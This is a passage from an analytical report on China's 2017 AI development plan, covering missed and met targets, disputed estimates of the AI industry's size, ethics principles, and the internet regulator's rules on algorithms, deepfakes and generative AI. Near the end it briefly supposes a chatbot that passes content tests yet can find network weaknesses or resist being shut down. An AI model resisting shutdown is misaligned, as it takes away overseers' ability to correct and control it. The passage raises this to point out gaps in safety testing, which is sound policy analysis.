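| Research and development spending, share of GDP | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Contribution of scientific and technological progress to growth | 55.3% | 60% | 60% |
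| Invention patents per 10,000 people | 6.3 | 12 | 15.8 |
| International patent applications | 30,500 | Double | 76,800 |
| World rank for citations of scientific papers | 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Revenue of high-tech companies, trillion yuan | 22.2 | 34 | 51 |

They count research spending as the only target that China missed, though they give no result for another indicator, the share of knowledge-intensive services in GDP. The shortfall of 0.1 percentage points amounts to about 100 billion yuan, some 40 times the funding for the four AI calls combined.

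Cheung and colleagues are cautious about the successes. Chinese leaders choose targets they expect to reach, because public failure is embarrassing. Only China uses the contribution of science to growth as a measure, and it is easy to distort. Critics of the patent figures argue that many Chinese patents protect minor improvements, although China has also made large gains in important fields.

The plan set no target for the share of research spending that went to basic research, but that share may be the most revealing figure for AI. It rose only from 5.1% to about 6%, compared with 16.6% in the United States, and Cheung and colleagues call this possibly the most remarkable failure of the period. The State Council had complained in 2017 that China lacked major original results in AI. The country spent far more on research by 2020, but most of the increase went to applying and developing ideas.

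### How large was the AI industry?

The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025. In September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice-minister of industry, put its size at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, with more than 2,600 companies, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that figure, the industry would have had to roughly triple in a year to reach the target.

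CAICT published a much higher estimate for 2020 of $43.4 billion, or about 300 billion yuan, but this was for the "AI industry", without the word "core", according to Ukranews' *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020*. China either reached twice its target or almost certainly missed it, depending on the figure used.

CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* puts the core industry above 900 billion yuan in 2024. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said it was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and had over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure is three times the target for that year and already above the 1 trillion yuan planned for 2030.

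These officials were probably not all counting the same thing. Going from 51 billion yuan in 2019 to 1.2 trillion in 2025 would require growth of almost 70% a year, but CAICT reports growth of 24% for 2024. The number of companies rose less than two and a half times, so the average company would have had to become about ten times as large. CAICT's figure of 300 billion yuan for 2020 fits the later figures much better, since reaching 900 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 32% a year. Most likely, the present "core" figures continue CAICT's wider count, and the vice-minister's narrower one was dropped.

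This matters for the verdict on 2025 as well. If the industry that Wang measured had also grown by 32% a year, it would have reached only about 270 billion yuan in 2025, well below the target. (A narrowly defined new industry could have grown faster, particularly after 2022, so this is only a rough check.)

City figures add to the doubt about the national total. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the capital's AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, or half of the national total. That implies about 700 billion for the country, compared with CAICT's 900 billion. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts that city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan after growth of more than 30%, which implies around 420 billion in 2024. Together, the two cities' 2024 figures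 come to about 770 billion, more than the national total implied by Beijing's figure. Shanghai probably counts more kinds of business than Beijing does.

Everyone who measured the AI industry's output had an interest in reporting a large number. CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for the industry's growth, and city governments compete to be known as the country's AI capital. Chinese companies do sell far more AI than they did in 2017, and some of their models are among the best in the world. But without an agreed definition of the industry, the output targets are a poor test of the plan.

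### Did the plan steer events?

Many foreign observers took the plan's dates as a forecast. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The warning assumes that the Chinese state can set a goal for an industry and direct companies, universities and cities towards it.

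Others see the plan mainly as a signal to local officials and investors of which technology the leadership favoured. On this view, officials and investors followed it for their own reasons, such as promotion, subsidies or profit. Cheung and colleagues describe Chinese industrial policy in roughly this way. In their account, planners know they lack information, so they announce priorities, expect too many companies to enter the market, and later clear away the failures. The planners compare themselves to American venture capitalists, who fund ten companies knowing that nine will fail. They are also willing to back a company that has already succeeded and declare it a national champion.

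Cheung and colleagues use the chip industry as their example. In July 2020 the State Council urged local governments to do all they could for chips and software. More than 13,000 new chip companies appeared in the first nine months of that year, twice the rate of 2019, and by October the planning commission was criticizing local governments for rushing in "blindly". One collapsed factory project in Wuhan was planned to cost 128 billion yuan, over 50 times the combined budget of the four AI megaproject calls. AI policy probably wasted less, because chip factories are far more expensive than AI software, but the case shows that local governments can react strongly and badly to a signal from the central government.

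Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, take a position between the two. They interviewed experts on Chinese AI and treat national and local government as central. But they attribute the industry's progress mainly to a favourable setting, people's quick adoption of AI products, and competition for talent and money between regions with different specialities. They found the strongest progress in consumer services, where companies needed customers more than the state. Interviews are good evidence of how the system works, but they cannot show how much of this progress would have happened without the plan.

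The record from 2017 to 2020 fits the signal view better. Central research funding was small and arrived late, companies had to add their own money, and the government mostly awarded the national platforms to firms that already led their fields. If central direction had been decisive, one would expect larger budgets and at least one leading company that owed its position to the plan.

The plan could still have a large effect as a signal, because the state was also a major customer. Police forces and city governments bought face recognition and video analysis systems, and their orders helped companies such as SenseTime and Hikvision to grow. It is difficult to say how many of these orders the plan caused, because the authorities were already buying such systems before 2017. Comparing pilot zones with other cities does not easily isolate the plan's effect either, since the ministry mostly chose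 places where AI was already doing well.

The signal view may also hold for the years of the 13th Five-Year Plan but fit later years poorly. Cheung and colleagues expected the failures in the chip industry to lead to more direct central control over fewer companies.

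## From the plans to ethics principles and binding AI rules

The 2017 AI plan set dates for rules as well as for industrial output, with the first ethical norms due by 2020 and initial laws and security assessment by 2025. China issued ethics principles in 2019 and binding rules on algorithms from 2021, which fits that schedule. The ethics principles came from the plan, but the evidence connecting the binding rules to it is much weaker, and the Cyberspace Administration led the writing of those rules.

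### The science ministry's principles and norms

In March 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. Its seven members included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and people from the online retailer JD.com and the face recognition firm Megvii. On 17 June the committee published eight principles, which DigiChina translated. Under the principles, developers should prevent abuse, remove bias from data and algorithms, spread the benefits of AI, protect privacy, and make systems secure and controllable. The committee also called for clear responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries, for international cooperation, and for "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes.

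The principles do not mention the 2017 plan, but the two are clearly connected. The ministry that ran the plan created the committee. The preamble lists "human-machine cooperation" and "swarm integrated intelligence" as features of the new stage of AI, which are close to two of Pan Yunhe's five research directions. The fifth principle repeats the plan's 2025 goal on security assessment almost word for word. The committee also wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan (2023) points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that this phrase was already in the 2017 plan and that Xi Jinping used a version of it in a 2018 speech.

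The committee treated controllability, like transparency and reliability, as something engineers improve over time. It did not say who must be able to control a system, or whether anyone must be able to switch it off. In the eighth principle, it called for continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI" but did not describe any.

Three weeks earlier, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released more explicit principles. The science ministry and the city government back the academy, according to Packt Hub. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reports that the 15 principles had the support of Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for research on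 the risks of artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. They also warn against a "malicious AI race" and urge caution about applications that could greatly affect employment.

Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing principles while sitting on the ministry's committee, which probably explains much of the overlap. The Beijing text does not cite the 2017 plan either, and research institutes and companies initiated it, so it is better described as related to the state's principles than as a step in carrying out the plan. The ministry's committee did not name general intelligence or superintelligence in its principles.

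The committee's next document, a set of ethical norms published on 25 September 2021, does name the 2017 plan. Its opening sentence presents the norms as implementing that plan and, in more detail, the 2019 principles. The English version, CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), contains six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The committee went much further on control than it had in 2019. The norms require that people be able to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or shut down a system at any time, and that AI always remain under human control.

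The norms also make humans "the ultimately responsible entities". This settles, at least in principle, whether an AI system can hold rights and duties of its own, a possibility the State Council's wording had left open in 2017.

However, as CSET notes, the norms contain no enforcement mechanism or penalties. The shutdown clause would be demanding if it were binding. It refers only to "humans", without specifying who should be able to shut a system down. A passenger could reasonably expect to stop a self-driving taxi, but it is less obvious who should be able to stop a bank's credit software or a city's camera network.

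The ministry also paid for legal research. It issued the AI megaproject's 2022 call explicitly to implement the 2017 plan, and one of the tasks was to study legislation for "trustworthy AI". The Ministry of Science and Technology wanted the winning team to:

- test whether at least ten existing legal institutions still work when AI is involved;
- propose laws on data, algorithms and the risks of AI products, and design a system of algorithm audits;
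- assess the legal environment in at least two industries, with self-driving cars, medicine and the courts as examples;
- run at least five experiments in social governance;
- deliver 20 or more legislative proposals, technical standards and reports.

Some of these targets were easy. For example, the system for assessing product risks had to cover only three kinds of risk. The call came out in August 2022, after the first binding rules had taken effect, so the research cannot have influenced the rules on recommendation algorithms. Projects were to run for three to five years, and their results could influence a future general AI law.

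### The internet regulator's binding rules

Companies must obey three sets of rules that the Cyberspace Administration issued with other ministries between 2021 and 2023. The first covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees. The second covers "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. The third covers generative AI services such as chatbots.

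| Rules | Issued | In force | Main duty | Legal basis in Article 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | File details of influential algorithms with the regulator | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, rules on internet services |
| Deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Label generated content that could mislead the public | The same four |
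| Generative AI services | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Assess security, file algorithms and take responsibility for content | The same three laws, plus the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress |

None of the three texts refers to the 2017 plan.

The recommendation rules, as translated by DigiChina, created an algorithm registry. A company whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days to file the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment report. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company has attached to them. Companies must also fill front pages and lists of hot topics with content that fits "mainstream value orientations". Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company like Tencent, but the authorities can also suspend a service's updates.

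The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), included in the AGORA database of AI laws, require providers to check users' real identities, prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice, and review what users type in and what the system produces.

The generative AI measures, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory or company that develops a model for its own use is exempt. The regulator's April 2023 draft would have required training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could meet. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

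The Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies added labelling rules in March 2025, which distinguish visible labels from labels hidden in a file's data. Article 1 of the rules, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), cites the Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier sets of rules. By then the regulator could build on existing AI rules without referring to any AI plan.

### News feeds, face swaps and delivery riders

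*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) argues that the first two sets of rules grew out of the Communist Party's concern about online content. The recommendation rules began with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push any values. The Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, soon replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. It ran three articles against recommendation algorithms in September 2017, and in April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

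The deep synthesis rules have a similar history. In February 2019 a video spread across the Chinese internet in which a user had swapped one actress's face for another's. That summer the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The regulator issued its first rules on such videos in November. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of legal problems to deal with by 2025. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, which had promoted it as a less alarming name for AI-generated content.

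In response to public complaints, regulators added duties that had little to do with content. In September 2020 a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms set deadlines so short that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article caused an outcry, and advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that it led to the clause protecting workers' pay and rest.

The timing supports this account, since the dispute over Toutiao began seven months before the State Council published its plan. The wording of the rules also supports it, since the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the recommendation rules, as Sheehan notes, or in the English text of the deep synthesis rules.

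The lack of any citation of the 2017 plan is only weak evidence that it had no influence on the rules. Drafters of Chinese regulations cite the laws that give them authority, and would have little reason to cite a policy plan even if they had followed it closely. The official explanations are a better test because they give policy reasons. In its 2019 answers to reporters, the Cyberspace Administration justified the audiovisual rules, the first on deepfakes, by citing risks to political, national and public security. The official questions and answers on the generative AI measures give as background the four laws in the table, harms such as false information and bias, and a remark by Xi to the Politburo about general AI. Neither account of the background mentions the 2017 plan. An article that accompanied the deep synthesis rules named the Central Committee's 2020 request, rather than the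 plan, as a policy source.

A Chinese commentary on the recommendation rules, *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, likewise treats them as a response to a problem in "network governance".

Sheehan's choice of cases favors the argument. The study covers the Cyberspace Administration's rules for public online services and leaves out rules on self-driving vehicles and medicine. In 2017 the State Council had singled out self-driving vehicles for early regulation, so the plan may have had more influence there.

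The planners also had indirect links to the internet regulator. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which several ministries had helped to create in 2017, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The industry ministry's CAICT led the work. Sheehan also lists Xue, Zeng and the science ministry's expert committee among the people and bodies that shape Chinese debate on AI rules. The first two sets of rules both require companies to have a system for "ethics review" of technology, which the science ministry was promoting at the time, but this requirement is only one item in a long list.

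The 2019 principles seem to have had little influence on how the regulator handled bias. In them, the committee called for eliminating discrimination from data and algorithms. The draft recommendation rules of August 2021 barred discriminatory or biased user tags, but the final version dropped that language. The generative AI measures, which came four years after the principles, do require providers to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics.

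Of the three sets of rules, those measures are the closest to the planning documents. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the planning commission were among the seven bodies that issued them, and neither had signed the first two sets. The measures encourage Chinese work on algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public platforms for training data, much as the Internet Plus AI plan had in 2016. No available drafting record shows that officials took these clauses from an earlier plan. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, still read the measures as focused particularly on the safety and security of content.

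Sheehan's account therefore better explains what China regulated first and why. The 2017 plan probably helped more generally, by making AI regulation an official goal and bringing together experts whom the internet regulator could consult.

### Did China meet the 2025 goal?

Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* (2025), an overview in a guide to law firms, compares China's laws with the plan's 2025 goal and finds that the basic structure "has largely taken shape". It includes in this structure the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, and the rules on algorithms and generated content.

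This count is generous. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, a month before the State Council published the plan, and the other two laws concern data in general. The Cyberspace Administration's rules do deal with AI, but as departmental rules they rank below laws passed by the legislature. If such rules are enough for an initial legal system, China had one by 2023.

The legislature nearly met the deadline with an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed in October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, one day after the target year ended. A new article commits the state in general terms to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, but it creates no detailed duties for AI companies.

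The other half of the goal, an ability to assess and control AI security, is harder to judge. The regulator started with little technical expertise. Officials who met with ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, about its algorithm filings "displayed little understanding of the technical details", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan quotes. In 2023, officials began accepting filings for generative models only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made the registry work more like a licensing system.

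A draft standard from October 2023 set specific tests for companies. According to Sheehan, at least 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable, and the model could refuse to answer only a limited number of these prompts. A later version became a national standard in November 2025. By then the authorities could test a public chatbot and keep it off the market.

The sensitive subjects in the draft included ideology, politics, race and gender. A model could pass tests on these subjects and still be good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, or resist being shut down. China's cybersecurity standards committee addressed a wider range of dangers, including loss of human control, in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 and a second version a year later, but companies do not have to follow the framework. China had reached the goal for content by the end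 of 2025, but the evidence that it can assess other dangers as well is much weaker.

### Ethics review, the 15th Five-Year Plan and a general AI law

The science ministry's work on ethics has since moved towards binding procedures. In July 2021 the ministry released a draft on the ethics of science and technology, which the Central Committee and the State Council turned into a joint policy document in March 2022. Sheehan notes that this document gives special attention to AI, medicine and the life sciences. In April 2026 the government released a trial version of specific rules on ethics reviews for AI, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

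Under the earlier draft, ethics committees would review AI projects and generally recheck approved ones at least once a year. Some projects would also need review by outside experts and a check every six months. These include systems that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. In an emergency, a committee would normally have 72 hours to decide. The trial version may differ in detail, but regular committee review is a more practical form of control than the 2021 norms' general requirement that AI remain under human control.

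The national planners have also given governance more attention. In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI and reports that AI safety appears in a five-year plan for the first time. The 2016 outline mentioned AI in four clauses, all in lists of technologies to develop. Some of the change reflects the growth of AI itself. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the present kind of AI became popular.

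The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan call for better AI laws and regulations, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, which indicates what the leadership meant by governance. The State Council asked for nearly the same combination in 2017. This suggests continuity, though any government would probably list similar measures for governing AI.

A general AI law has taken longer. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft for the legislature. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the State Council would submit a draft during 2024, but the Council did not do so. In April 2024 a group of Chinese law schools and institutes published their own model law, which would require a licence for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest.

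In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Research is an early stage, and the government had expected to draft the law three years earlier. In April a legislative official, Wang Hongyu, signalled what MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls a "tailored" approach.

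The State Council used more ambitious language in its legislative plan of 11 May 2026, in which it promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But the bills for the legislature listed in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) concern subjects such as childcare, finance and road traffic, and none is a general AI law. Chinese laws usually go through three readings, so a general AI law looked unlikely to pass before 2027. The 2017 plan's last legal goal, a more comprehensive system of laws, norms and policies, is not due until 2030, the final year of the 15th Five-Year Plan.
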